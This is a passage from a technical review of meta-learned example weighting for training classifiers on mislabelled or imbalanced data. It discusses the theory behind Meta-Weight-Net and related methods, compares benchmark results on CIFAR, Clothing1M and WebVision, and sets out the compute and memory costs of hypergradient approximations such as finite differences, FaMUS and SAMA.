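Shu and colleagues prove two theorems. The first bounds the derivative of the clean-set loss with respect to φ, taken through the virtual update, by C/√T over T steps, the same kind of bound that Ren and colleagues proved for the clean gradient. The second shows that the gradient of the weighted training loss tends to zero.

The first theorem requires α = k/T for a constant k, and a β that shrinks like 1/√T. In the experiments, β stayed fixed, and α was 0.1 for the first 80 of 100 epochs on imbalanced data and the first 36 of 40 epochs under uniform noise, then dropped by a factor of ten twice. This is a large departure from the theorem, because if no gradient is longer than ρ, T steps of size k/T can't move θ further than kρ in total, however large T is. Setting k = 0.1T would give α = 0.1, but the bound contains a term proportional to k/√T,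 which would then grow with T.

A worse problem is that shrinking α makes the first theorem almost trivial. The derivative with respect to φ is proportional to α, as the φ update formula shows. If the weight function's slope is at most δ, the derivative's norm is at most αρ²δ, so with α = k/T its square falls like 1/T². This is much faster than the theorem's 1/√T rate and holds even if φ never moves, so a weighting network that learned nothing would satisfy the theorem.

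The second theorem has a different weakness. Its proof needs the β values to have a finite sum, but step sizes that shrink like 1/√T don't. One conference reviewer doubted both proofs as submitted, because the sums in them did not seem to cancel, and still had doubts after the reply. The published proof of the first theorem addresses that objection by accounting for every change in θ, which is why α has to be so small. The evidence for convergence is therefore experimental. Shu and colleagues plotted the training and clean-set losses for imbalanced data and both kinds of label noise, and both losses settled.

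### Where one curve is not enough

Meta-Weight-Net still can't separate the real ambulance from the car mislabelled as one, because their losses are equal and it therefore gives them the same weight. Their alignments were 0.81 and −0.09, and the change in the shared weight depends on the sum of the alignments of all the examples at that loss. The weight rises if there are fewer than nine mislabelled cars per ambulance and falls if there are more, so either the mislabelled cars gain weight or the ambulances lose it.

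This lowers accuracy considerably when the errors differ from class to class. Shu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *CMW-Net*, tested flip noise, which can arise when annotators confuse similar classes. The classes that receive wrong labels grow, while the classes that lose images shrink but keep mostly correct labels. Correct images in the smaller classes can then have higher losses than mislabelled images in the larger ones. With 40% flip noise on CIFAR-10, Meta-Weight-Net learned to give more weight to images with higher losses, which is wrong for the mislabelled images. With 60% it scored 68.55%, slightly below ordinary training, while Ren and colleagues' rule, which doesn't restrict the weights to a function of the loss, reached 88.22%. The hypergradient evidently contained the right information, but a function of the loss alone couldn't use it.

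CMW-Net (Class-aware Meta-Weight-Net) gives the weighting network a second input, the size of the example's labelled class. Before training, a clustering algorithm sorts the classes into three groups by size. The network still has 100 hidden units but now has three outputs, one for each group, and an example's weight comes from the output for its class's group. The three outputs share the hidden layer, which limits overfitting. With one group, the method reduces to Meta-Weight-Net. Training uses the same three updates.

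Under flip noise, the three curves differed as they should. The curves for the small and medium classes, which contained few wrong labels, favoured harder images, while the curve for the large classes fell at high loss. Accuracy at 60% flip noise rose to 91.28%. On a 50-class subset of WebVision, a collection of web images with unequal class sizes and wrong labels, the curve for small classes rose and the other two fell.

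Class size works here because it happens to correlate with the error rate. If two classes are equally large and only one contains errors, they fall into the same group and get the same curve. Class size can't distinguish the two ambulance images either, since both are labelled "ambulance".

CMW-Net also provides the best evidence that a learned weighting function can be reused. Shu and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 with artificial noise, froze it, and applied it to much larger datasets, where it needed no clean set or virtual updates. Only the clustering of class sizes had to be rerun. On an imbalanced version of ImageNet, adding the frozen function to an existing method raised accuracy from 35.6% to 39.5%. On the full WebVision, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 77.9%, but that run was also longer and blended the given labels with the classifier's predictions, so the weights probably account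 for only part of the gain.

### What should the network take as input?

The weighting network's input can be made more informative than the raw loss while still using only the classifier's output. A loss of 1 may be typical at the start of training and extreme near the end. In *Model-Agnostic Meta Learning for Class Imbalance Adaptation*, Rao, Han and Huang (2026) work with text and standardise each loss, subtracting the batch's average and dividing by its standard deviation, before passing it to a small weighting network. The input then measures how hard an example is relative to the rest of its batch. For tasks that label every word, they use the highest loss of any word in the sentence, so one difficult name in a long, easy sentence still affects the input. Removing the learned weights from their system lowered the F1 score, averaged over classes, by 0.3 to 3.1 points on six imbalanced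 datasets. However, standardising makes an example's weight depend once again on the rest of its batch.

Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022), in *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, give the weighting network a list of margins instead of the loss. For each class, the margin is the probability of the labelled class minus the probability of that class. The loss depends only on the probability of the labelled class, so it cannot distinguish an image that the classifier confuses with one particular class from an image that it finds unclear in general. The margin for the labelled class is always zero, and its position in the list reveals the label. They wanted to train classifiers that resist tiny malicious changes to an image, and they found that such changes often push the prediction to a class other than the nearest competitor, which a single margin would miss.

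But the ambulance and the mislabelled car have the same label and the same predicted probabilities, so no function of the label and the classifier's output, including the margin, can separate them. To tell them apart, the weighting network needs some information about the image itself.

In *Selective classification using a robust meta-learning approach*, Jain, Shanmugam and Shenoy (2024) use a second full-sized image network to compute the weight from the image alone. Because this network needs no label, it also works on new images after training, and its output then serves as a score for deciding when the classifier should decline to answer. To make the score track uncertainty, they add to the clean-set loss the variance of the classifier's predictions when some of its units are randomly switched off.

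In a synthetic regression task, the learned weights were high for examples that were rare in training but common in the clean set, and low for examples with noisy labels. These weights are good for training but seem poorly suited to deciding when to decline to answer. The rule is to decline when the score is high, so the model would still answer inputs of a kind with noisy labels. A weighting network that doesn't see the label can tell an ambulance from a car, but it gives a mislabelled car the same weight as a correctly labelled car that looks like it.

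Du and colleagues compared different inputs to a small weighting network, keeping everything else the same. They trained image classifiers on real images plus a roughly equal number of computer-generated ones, with a clean set drawn from the same distribution as the test images. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over all their benchmarks and for three individual benchmarks.

| Input to the weighting network | Average | CelebA (faces) | Texture | Sketch |
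|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 68.26 | 78.52 | 24.44 | 76.62 |
| Raw pixels | 68.20 | 73.63 | 24.31 | 74.38 |
| Training loss | 69.85 | 78.28 | 28.96 | 78.10 |
| The classifier's internal features | 71.77 | 83.39 | 29.72 | 72.47 |
| Hand-built features | 73.75 | 85.01 | 29.38 | 79.06 |

Raw pixels contain the most information but gave the worst results. Du and colleagues attribute this partly to the weighting network, which has only three layers and can't learn to interpret images. A larger network would need more memory, because the φ update requires storing two extra gradient vectors as long as φ. Using the classifier's internal features as input avoids the need for a larger network, because the classifier has already processed the images, but on Sketch this did worse than ordinary training.

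The hand-built features describe where an example lies relative to the rest of the data. They include its similarity to its three nearest neighbours in the training set and in the clean set, its distance from the centre of its class in each set, and the share of its neighbours that have the same label. The last feature is the one needed for the driving data, because most of the real ambulance's neighbours would be ambulances with the same label, while most of the mislabelled car's neighbours would be cars labelled "car". This feature also separates the mislabelled car from a correctly labelled one.

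Other features record whether an image is real or generated, and how often a separate classifier got the example right and then wrong during an earlier training run. Computing these features requires training that classifier and encoding every image with an image-generation model to find its neighbours, all before the weighting starts. Neighbour features also assume that wrong labels are scattered. If annotators mislabelled a whole cluster of similar images in the same way, the neighbours would agree with one another, and the label share would be highest where the labels are wrong.

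## How much did it improve accuracy on mislabelled and imbalanced images?

In 2018, Ren and colleagues raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels from 67.97% to 86.92%. Random weights reached 86.06% in the same experiment, so most of that gain didn't depend on finding the wrong labels. Later tests gave better evidence that learned weights help, but from 2020, methods that train without a clean set outperformed them on several of the same benchmarks.

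### A few fours among thousands of nines

Ren and colleagues first tested class imbalance on 5,000 MNIST images of the digits 4 and 9. Nines outnumbered fours by up to 200 to 1, and at that ratio there were only about 25 fours. The clean set was ten images, split evenly between the two digits and taken from the training set, so the method used no extra data.

The baselines were the usual remedies for imbalance: weighting each class by its inverse frequency, drawing class-balanced batches, and hard-example mining. At a class ratio of 200 to 1, the error rate with learned weights had risen by only about two percentage points, averaged over ten runs, while all the baselines did much worse. This is impressive for a method using ten validation images, but telling a 4 from a 9 is easy, and the gains on photographs were smaller.

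### Random weights did nearly as well

The label-noise tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. In one test, Ren and colleagues gave 40% of the images a random wrong label (uniform noise) and used 1,000 clean images. In the other, they relabelled 40% of the images in every class as "background", as if annotators had overlooked the object, and used ten clean images per class. For a fair comparison, they fine-tuned some of the competing methods on the clean images. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

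| Method | Uniform, CIFAR-10 | Uniform, CIFAR-100 | Background, CIFAR-10 | Background, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.97 | 50.66 | 59.54 | 37.82 |
| Random weights | 86.06 | 58.01 | 69.51 | 36.56 |
| Clean images only | 46.64 | 9.94 | 15.90 | 8.06 |
| Ordinary training, then fine-tuning | 78.66 | 54.52 | 82.82 | 54.23 |
| Random weights, then fine-tuning | 86.55 | 58.54 | – | – |
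| Learned weights | 86.92 | 61.34 | 86.73 | 59.30 |

The random control draws a number for each example from a bell curve centred on zero, replaces the negative numbers with zero, and normalises the rest. About half of each batch therefore gets zero weight at every step, whether its labels are right or wrong. One divided by the sum of the squared weights is a common measure of how many equally weighted examples a batch is worth, and it comes to about 32 for a batch of 100 with these random weights. Training steps based on so few examples are noisy, which probably makes individual labels harder to memorise.

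Ren and colleagues suggested that random weights act as a strong regulariser, and that this is enough under uniform noise. This is plausible because, with 40% uniform noise, 60% of the cat photographs still have the label "cat" and only about 4% have the label "dog", so a network that can't memorise exceptions will still learn the right answer.

On CIFAR-10, learned weights raised accuracy by 19.0 points and random weights raised it by 18.1, so this test gives very little evidence about whether the learned weights pick out wrong labels. The CIFAR-100 test is a bit more informative. Learned weights beat random weights with fine-tuning by 2.8 points, although the learned result varied a lot between runs (±2.06). Better evidence comes from the weights themselves. Ren and colleagues took a half-trained classifier and computed weights for images it had never seen, some of which they had relabelled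 as background. Most of the mislabelled images got a weight of zero.

The baseline was also weak because it was measured at the end of training, when the network had memorised many wrong labels. In *DivideMix*, Li, Socher and Hoi (2020) found that ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with 50% uniform noise scored 79.4% at its best epoch but averaged 57.9% over the last ten. Stopping at the best epoch would have recovered up to 21 points without sample weights. Li and colleagues picked that epoch by test accuracy, so a real project would recover somewhat less. Ren and colleagues tried early stopping only in the background test.

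### When one class absorbs the errors

The background test is harder to pass by regularisation alone, because the correct label has a much narrower majority than under uniform noise. A photograph of a cat has a 60% chance of the label "cat" and a 40% chance of the label "background". On CIFAR-10, the background class ends up with 46% of all the labels, and 78% of those are wrong.

Random weights were 17 points behind learned weights here on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 they did slightly worse than ordinary training. (That CIFAR-100 figure is identical, down to its margin of error, to the one for another baseline, so one of them may be a copying mistake.)

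However, other methods that used the same clean images came close on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training with early stopping, followed by fine-tuning on the clean images, reached 85.19%, achieving 25.7 of the 27.2 points gained by learned weights. The best of the other methods reached 85.98%, and its margin of error overlaps with that of learned weights, but it was also given the true share of wrong labels in each class. On CIFAR-100, learned weights beat the best fine-tuned method by 3.5 points. The clean images clearly helped in this test, but on CIFAR-10 it made little difference whether they were used to set the weights or as extra training data.

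Training with learned weights also did not need early stopping. When Ren and colleagues raised the share of wrong labels from zero to 50%, their method lost 6% in accuracy, while ordinary training lost more than 40%.

### Meta-Weight-Net and its closest rival

In 2019, Shu and colleagues repeated the uniform test and added flip noise, which switches a label only to one of two similar classes. Every method that needed a clean set used the same 1,000 images. The most serious competitor was GLC, published the year before by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which uses the clean set to estimate how often each true class receives each label and corrects the loss accordingly. The uniform-noise results come from a large network (Wide ResNet-28-10) and the others from a much smaller one (ResNet-32).

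| Data | Ordinary training | Fine-tuning | Ren and colleagues' weights | GLC | Meta-Weight-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | 68.07 | 80.47 | 86.92 | 88.28 | 89.27 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% uniform | 53.12 | 78.75 | 82.24 | 83.49 | 84.07 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | 51.11 | 52.49 | 60.79 | 61.31 | 67.73 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% uniform | 30.92 | 38.16 | 48.15 | 50.81 | 58.75 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% flip | 70.77 | 74.07 | 85.66 | 88.92 | 87.54 |
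| CIFAR-100, 40% flip | 43.01 | 46.37 | 50.98 | 62.22 | 58.64 |
| CIFAR-10, no wrong labels | 92.89 | 93.23 | 89.25 | 91.02 | 92.04 |
| CIFAR-100, no wrong labels | 70.50 | 70.72 | 64.11 | 65.42 | 70.11 |

Meta-Weight-Net's largest lead was on CIFAR-100 with 60% uniform noise, where it reached 58.75% accuracy and GLC reached 50.81%. Shu and colleagues describe this 7.9-point lead as an accuracy gain of more than 15%, which is true only in relative terms.

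The Meta-Weight-Net experiments did not include a random-weight baseline. Ren and colleagues' random-weight control scored 58.01% on CIFAR-100 with 40% uniform noise, using the same kind of network, and Meta-Weight-Net scored almost 10 points higher. On CIFAR-10 the difference was about 3 points. The CIFAR-100 results are therefore much stronger evidence that the learned weights carry information about the labels.

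At 40% flip noise, GLC was more accurate than Meta-Weight-Net by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on CIFAR-100, but at 20% Meta-Weight-Net was slightly ahead. GLC's lead at 40% makes sense because it assumes that label errors depend only on the true class, which is true of flip noise. A table of error rates then describes the noise completely, while Meta-Weight-Net weights each example using only its loss. If label errors are known to depend only on the true class, correcting the loss is probably a better use of the clean set than weighting examples.

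### The price when the labels are right

The last two rows of the table show how the methods affect accuracy when the training images are neither mislabelled nor imbalanced. With the small network, Ren and colleagues' weights lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.89% to 89.25%, which means about 50% more errors. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by 6.4 points with the small network and 7.0 with the large one. Meta-Weight-Net lowered accuracy by less than a point on either dataset with the small network, and by a little over a point with the large one.

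Ren and colleagues had seen a small drop in accuracy in their own experiments, which they attributed to the clean set being a small, biased sample of the data. Another likely reason is that their rule discards every example with a negative alignment, including good images when all the labels are right. Meta-Weight-Net only gives such images a lower weight.

Anyone unsure whether their labels are bad should therefore be more careful with per-example weights than with a weighting network. Shu and colleagues' results also suggest that fine-tuning is a low-compute alternative for good data, because it improved slightly on ordinary training in both rows with no wrong labels.

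### Rare classes in photographs

To test class imbalance, Shu and colleagues removed images from the CIFAR classes so that each class was smaller than the last, and the largest had up to 200 times as many images as the smallest. The clean set had ten images per class. They compared the learned weights with Class-Balanced, a formula that sets each class's weight from its number of examples and needs no clean set.

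| Data, largest to smallest class | Ordinary training | Class-Balanced | Fine-tuning | Ren and colleagues' weights | Meta-Weight-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 200 to 1 | 65.68 | 68.89 | 66.08 | 66.51 | 68.91 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 to 1 | 70.36 | 74.57 | 71.33 | 74.16 | 75.21 |
| CIFAR-100, 200 to 1 | 34.84 | 36.23 | 38.22 | 33.38 | 37.91 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 to 1 | 38.32 | 39.60 | 41.83 | 40.23 | 42.09 |

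Meta-Weight-Net's gains on imbalanced images were modest. On CIFAR-10, it beat the formula by less than a point at every level of imbalance, and at 200 to 1 the two were nearly tied. On CIFAR-100 its lead over the formula was larger, up to 2.5 points, but fine-tuning on the clean images did about as well at high imbalance. At 200 to 1, the smallest CIFAR-100 class has only two images in the training set but ten in the clean set.

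Average accuracy understates the improvement on the rarest classes. On CIFAR-10 with a 200 to 1 class imbalance, a network trained the ordinary way correctly classified 6.5% of trucks, the rarest class, and mistook 59.4% for automobiles. A network trained with Meta-Weight-Net correctly classified 31.4% and mistook 42.0% for automobiles, so it still got more than two thirds of trucks wrong.

### Methods that need no clean set

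A year after Meta-Weight-Net, DivideMix did better without a clean set to guide training. It trains two networks at once. After each epoch, it fits two bell curves to the losses of all the training images, one for low losses and one for high. An image that probably belongs to the high-loss group stays in the training set without its label, and the two networks together predict a new one. Each network trains on the split that the other produced, so that neither keeps reinforcing its own mistakes.

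On CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, DivideMix reached 94.9% accuracy, against 86.9% for Ren and colleagues' weights. On CIFAR-100 it reached 75.2%, against 61.3%. The DivideMix paper lists Ren and colleagues' figures under 20% noise, but they come from experiments with 40%. DivideMix also used a smaller network. It probably did better mainly because it discards only the label of a mislabelled image and still learns from the image itself, whereas a weight of zero discards both.

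Part of DivideMix's lead comes from techniques other than its treatment of labels. It blends pairs of training images and their labels (a technique called mixup), uses several altered copies of each image, and averages the predictions of two networks. Adding mixup to ordinary training raised its best score from 79.4% to 87.1% at 50% uniform noise. Ren and colleagues and Shu and colleagues used plainer training recipes, so the comparison makes weighting itself look weaker than it is.

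It is disputed whether these rivals work without clean data. *Variational Rectification Inference for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026), introduced below, objects that DivideMix and similar methods need clean images to tune their settings, 5,000 of them for CIFAR. Li and colleagues did use a small validation set to choose one setting for each CIFAR experiment. But they used one fixed group of settings for both web datasets, Clothing1M and WebVision, so the objection is weaker there.

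The comparison is fairer when competing methods also get clean labels. In *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained networks normally on noisy data, then used a small set of clean labels to fit a linear classifier to the learned features. On Clothing1M, this beat some sophisticated methods that also use clean labels. It also improved on DivideMix, especially when the label errors depended on the class or the image. The approach works only if the network's design suits the task, but its simplicity makes it a strong baseline. The results suggest that wrong labels often damage a network's final decisions more than its features.

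### Later results and a re-run

Newer clean-set methods mostly do more than weight examples. *Variational Rectification Inference for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026) replaces each example's single weight with one number per class, which rescales the classifier's score for that class. A small network produces these numbers from the image's features and label, and learns through a virtual update, as Meta-Weight-Net does.

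The results depend on the kind of label error. On CIFAR-100 with 40% of the labels wrong in ways that depend on the image, the method reached 68.17% accuracy, against 66.11% for the best competing method that trains without a clean set. With 40% flip noise it reached 67.81%, well below the 73.73% of ELR, a 2020 method that discourages a network from moving away from what it learned early in training. Both flip-noise results used ResNet-34.

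Zhang and colleagues re-ran Meta-Weight-Net in 2025 and found severe overfitting. With 50% uniform noise, accuracy fell from 85.6% at the best epoch to 74.5% at the last on CIFAR-10, and from 58.2% to 46.5% on CIFAR-100. With 40% flip noise on CIFAR-10, it fell from 88.6% to 77.8%. Zhang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so they had little reason to tune this one carefully, but the pattern is believable. Their runs lasted at least 100 epochs, whereas Shu and colleagues trained for only 40 under uniform noise. Mislabelled images keep much of their weight, so a longer run gives the network time to memorise them.

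At its best epoch, Meta-Weight-Net still beat ordinary training in all six of the re-run's settings, by 3.6 to 15.7 points. A project with a clean set can also use that set to decide when to stop training, but the score on it will be misleadingly high if the same images were used to learn the weights.

### Human errors are harder

The CIFAR-N datasets contain the CIFAR images with labels from human annotators, and in the worst version of CIFAR-10N about 40% of the labels are wrong. In *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026), ordinary training reached 61.82% accuracy on this version. A loss function designed to limit the influence of badly fitted examples raised that to 75.34% without using a clean set. On CIFAR-100N, the same loss function raised accuracy only from 49.68% to 51.56%.

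Zhang and colleagues tested their own weighting rule on these data, using 2,000 clean images. Its accuracy was 85.6% on the worst CIFAR-10N labels, against 83.8% for the best competing method, and 64.7% on CIFAR-100N, against 61.2%. These are useful gains, but the competing methods did not have the clean images, so some of the advantage may come from the extra information rather than from the weights.

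Part of the difficulty is that real errors are hard to find. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) compared ways of spotting wrong labels from a network's training behaviour. Each method flagged as many images as there were wrong labels, so for every wrong label it missed, it flagged a correct one by mistake. On Clothing1M, where about 38% of the labels are wrong, the best method missed 28% of the wrong labels. On Food-101N, a set of food photographs from the web, the best method missed 33%.

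Replacing suspicious labels doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026), the replacement labels for mislabelled images in CIFAR-100N were right only 31% of the time, and 52% of the time they were the same wrong labels the annotators had given. Networks learn the annotators' mistakes and then repeat them, which a trusted set could in principle prevent.

Clothing1M is the best available record of progress on real labelling errors, and progress has been slow. In 2019, Meta-Weight-Net scored 73.72% with 7,000 clean images, compared with 68.94% for ordinary training, but it was only a quarter of a point ahead of the next method. DivideMix reached 74.76% in 2020, Zhang and colleagues' rule reached 74.16% in 2025, and the 2026 method that rescales class scores reached 75.19%. With 10,000 test images, each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points from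 chance alone. Differences in set-up matter even more, as ELR is listed at 72.87% in the 2025 comparison and 74.81% in the 2026 one.

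## What does the extra gradient cost, and which approximations reduce it?

Learning the weights makes each training step several times slower, which is hard to justify when the gain on real labelling errors is only a few points. Most of the extra time is spent differentiating the clean-set loss through the virtual update, so the main approximations compute that derivative differently or less often.

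### Counting the passes

An ordinary training step makes two passes through the network: a forward pass, which computes the predictions and losses, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. Ren and colleagues' algorithm makes six:

1. a forward pass on the training batch;
2. a backward pass on the training batch, which gives the virtual update;
3. a forward pass on the clean batch, using the virtual parameters;
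4. a backward pass on the clean batch, which gives the clean gradient;
5. a backward pass through pass 2, which turns the clean gradient into one derivative per trial weight;
6. a backward pass on the training batch with the real weights.

The last pass can reuse the predictions from the first, because both start from θ. Ren and colleagues assumed that pass 5 takes about as long as a forward pass. Running six passes instead of two gives the threefold slowdown mentioned earlier.

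Later measurements were higher. Zhang and Pfister (2021), in *Learning Fast Sample Re-weighting Without Reward Data*, re-implemented the algorithm and found it took 4.2 to 5.4 times as long as ordinary training on three image networks. Choe, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Making Scalable Meta Learning Practical*, fine-tuned BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters, and found that differentiating through the updates made training six times slower.

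Pass 5 seems to be the main reason for the slowdown. In *Faster Meta Update Strategy for Noise-Robust Deep Learning*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) timed Meta-Weight-Net and found that passes 4 and 5 together took more than 80% of the computation. Training it on about 50,000 web images could take four days on four GPUs. The 80% figure doesn't fit well with their estimate that such methods take three to seven times as long as ordinary training. The remaining passes amount to at least two ordinary steps, so if they took less than a fifth of the time, training would take more than ten times as long. One of the figures is probably off, but pass 5 clearly takes much longer than a forward pass in practice.

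### Why it needs so much memory

During a forward pass, the software stores every layer's output for the backward pass. In ordinary training, it frees each output once the backward pass has used it. Here, pass 5 uses these outputs again, along with the intermediate results of pass 2, so the software has to keep both in memory while it processes the clean batch with a second copy of the parameters.

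Zhang and Pfister measured 54% to 270% more GPU memory use than in ordinary training. For BERT-base, Choe and colleagues measured 22.9 gigabytes against 7.8. (Their paper gives the unit as megabytes, but BERT-base's parameters alone take about 440 megabytes.) The original Meta-Weight-Net ran out of memory when they tried it on ImageNet with batches of 256 images.

### Second-order software without a Hessian

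A backward pass through a backward pass sounds as if it must involve the Hessian of the training loss, but one-step unrolling doesn't need it. Write L(θ, φ) for the weighted training loss, and v for the clean gradient at the virtual parameters, ∇G(θ̂). The chain rule gives

∇_φ G(θ̂(φ)) = −α M v

where M is the matrix of mixed derivatives. Each entry of M measures how fast the slope of L along one parameter in θ changes as one parameter in φ changes. For Meta-Weight-Net, M has 301 rows and one column per classifier parameter, whereas the Hessian has millions of rows and millions of columns.

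If every example has its own trial weight, row i of M is the ordinary gradient ∇ℓ_i(θ), and entry i of M v is the gradient alignment ∇ℓ_i(θ)·v. The Hessian is needed only when a method unrolls two or more inner steps or uses the full hypergradient.

Computing the alignments directly would require storing one gradient per example, which takes 44 gigabytes for a batch of 100 with BERT-base. Pass 5 avoids this storage by computing all the dot products together, but it requires keeping the record of pass 2.

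### Measuring the alignment by moving θ

The alignment a_i = v · ∇ℓ_i(θ) is the rate at which example i's loss changes as θ moves in the direction v. It can therefore be estimated by shifting θ a little in each direction and comparing the losses:

a_i ≈ [ℓ_i(θ + ηv) − ℓ_i(θ − ηv)] / (2η)

Here η sets the size of the shift. The same idea works for a weighting network:

∇_φ G ≈ −α [∇_φ L(θ + ηv, φ) − ∇_φ L(θ − ηv, φ)] / (2η)

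Du and colleagues still used this finite-difference estimate in 2026. They take the virtual step, compute the clean gradient there, make the two shifted copies of θ, and run the training batch through each copy to get the gradient with respect to φ. The difference between these two gradients gives the update. Every pass is first-order, so the software can free each pass's memory before starting the next.

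Finite differences replace pass 5 with two forward passes and two short backward passes through the weighting network, so the number of passes doesn't fall. The saving comes from avoiding the stored record. In Choe and colleagues' BERT test, using finite differences at every step cut memory from 22.9 to 10.8 gigabytes. Training was 1.6 times faster than differentiating through the updates, but still 3.9 times slower than ordinary fine-tuning.

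The estimate is inaccurate if the shift is too large or too small. Suppose an example's loss behaves like e^s as θ moves a distance s along v, so the true slope at s = 0 is 1. A shift of 1 gives an estimate of 1.18, and a shift of 0.1 gives 1.002. But with a tiny shift the two losses are almost equal, so rounding error becomes a large part of their difference. With 32-bit numbers, a shift of 10⁻⁶ can give an error of 4% or 5%. With 16-bit numbers, which many large models use to save memory, a shift of 0.001 can give an error of more than a third.

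The distance moved also depends on the length of v. Choe and colleagues set η to 1/‖v‖, so each copy is a distance of 1 from θ, or about 0.0001 per parameter on average for BERT-base. They report that this works across many tasks without tuning, although they reduced the distance to 0.3 in one of their experiments. Du and colleagues' pseudocode uses a fixed η, so the copies move closer to θ as the clean gradient shrinks, which makes rounding errors matter more.

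Meta-Weight-Net computes each weight from the example's loss, and that input must stay at its value at θ. An easy mistake is to feed the losses at the shifted parameters into the weighting network, so that the finite difference also includes the change in the weights. In the earlier example with the weight sigmoid(φℓ), this would double every example's effect on φ when φ = 0. At other values of φ, it would also change the examples' relative effects.

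### Using only some of the layers

The alignment is a sum over layers, so another way to save time is to leave most of them out. Xu and colleagues' method, FaMUS, trains a small network that selects which layers to include, using each layer's average training gradient from the virtual update. A penalty keeps the number of included layers near four.

On the CIFAR datasets, this cut the time per step from 933 to 284 milliseconds for Meta-Weight-Net and from 839 to 244 for Ren and colleagues' algorithm. Accuracy did not suffer, and rose slightly at every noise level they tested. Xu and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the layers, on CIFAR-100 with 60% uniform noise:

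| Layers used for the weighting network's gradient | Time per step (ms) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 933 | 61.7 |
| 4 random layers | 764 | 61.2 |
| 16 random layers | 899 | 62.1 |
| 4th block of layers (of 12) | 718 | 60.8 |
| Last block | 326 | 61.4 |
| FaMUS, about 4 learned layers | 284 | 62.9 |

Choosing layers at random saves little because the backward pass must run from the output down to the lowest chosen layer, and a random choice usually includes one near the bottom. Choosing only the last block needs no learned selection and gives almost the same speed as FaMUS, but scores 0.3 points lower than using every layer.

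Most of FaMUS's 1.2-point gain over the full gradient comes from a second loss term that Xu and colleagues added. This term trains the weighting network to make the average training gradient in the last layer match the clean one. Without it, FaMUS scored 62.0%, so choosing layers gained only 0.3 points. These scores are the best on the test images at any point in training, so they slightly overstate every method's accuracy.

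Zhang and Pfister went further and kept only the last layer's gradient, as in the earlier calculation for the ambulance and the mislabelled car. Forward passes supply that layer's inputs and errors, and the rest is a matrix multiplication. The virtual classifier needs its own copy of only the last layer and shares the other layers with the real one.

This added 47% to 87% to the time of ordinary training, compared with 319% to 443% for Ren and colleagues' algorithm. It used 1.9% to 34% more memory, compared with 54% to 270% more. Zhang and Pfister measured the gradients in several layers and found that the last one contributed most to the changes in the weights. On CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, the number of layers made little difference to the accuracy of Ren and colleagues' algorithm. In Zhang and Pfister's method, fewer layers gave better results.

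The shortcut ignores the lower layers and uses only the classifier's final features, which may be poor early in training. Zhang and Pfister usually train with equal weights for a few epochs first, which should reduce this problem.

They also replaced the clean set with a class-balanced store of 2,000 to 5,000 training examples, updated after every epoch. The store holds the examples whose loss falls most after the virtual update, on the assumption that a network finds wrong labels harder to fit. This adds little computation and nobody has to check labels, but some of the stored labels may be wrong. When 80% of the training labels were wrong, more mislabelled examples entered the store and accuracy fell sharply.

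### Updating the weights less often

A weighting network doesn't have to be updated at every step. If an update to its parameters φ takes as long as three ordinary training steps, training takes four times as long with an update at every step, but only 1.3 times as long with an update at every tenth step. The steps in between use weights from a slightly outdated φ. This doesn't work for Ren and colleagues' rule, which computes new weights for each batch, so the batches in between would have no weights.

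Choe and colleagues designed their method, SAMA, around infrequent updates. It replaces the inverse Hessian in the full hypergradient with the identity matrix. The result is again −M v, up to a scale factor, but M and v are evaluated after several real training steps instead of around one virtual step, so no virtual update is needed. In a small regression problem with a known answer, the approximate hypergradient pointed in nearly the right direction, though it was slightly less accurate than a method that estimates the inverse.

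SAMA computes M v by finite differences, so an update needs three ordinary backward passes: one on the clean batch and one at each shifted copy of θ. This makes it easier to split a batch across several GPUs, because the software that averages their gradients while computation continues works only for ordinary gradients. SAMA runs the first two passes separately on each GPU and averages gradients only in the third.

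The table shows results for BERT-base trained to classify news articles from the AGNews dataset by topic, using labels generated by rough rules. SAMA's Adam correction is explained below.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Examples per second | Memory per GPU (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.79 | 169 | 7.8 |
| Differentiating through the updates | 85.78 | 28 | 22.9 |
| Finite differences at every step | 86.36 | 44 | 10.8 |
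| SAMA without the Adam correction | 86.55 | 138 | 10.3 |
| SAMA | 89.05 | 135 | 11.1 |
| SAMA on four GPUs | 89.02 | 298 | 6.5 |

SAMA took only about 1.26 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Choe and colleagues' settings for these text datasets update φ every ten steps, which probably explains most of the speed. With finite differences, each update of φ added the equivalent of 2.9 ordinary steps. Spreading that over ten steps would give a slowdown of 1.29, close to SAMA's.

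Training was 2.2 times faster with four GPUs than with one. Each GPU computed v from its own part of the clean batch, so the clean gradients were noisier than a shared one would have been, but accuracy hardly changed. Choe and colleagues did not have the computing power to test models with more than a billion parameters.

### When the real step uses Adam

The virtual update is a plain gradient step even when the real one uses momentum or Adam. Leaving out momentum does little harm, because the carried-over part of the step doesn't depend on the new weights. Example i's gradient is still multiplied by −α in the step, so the formula for the derivative doesn't change. Ideally, the clean gradient would be measured at the point the classifier will reach with momentum, but that is usually close to the point used.

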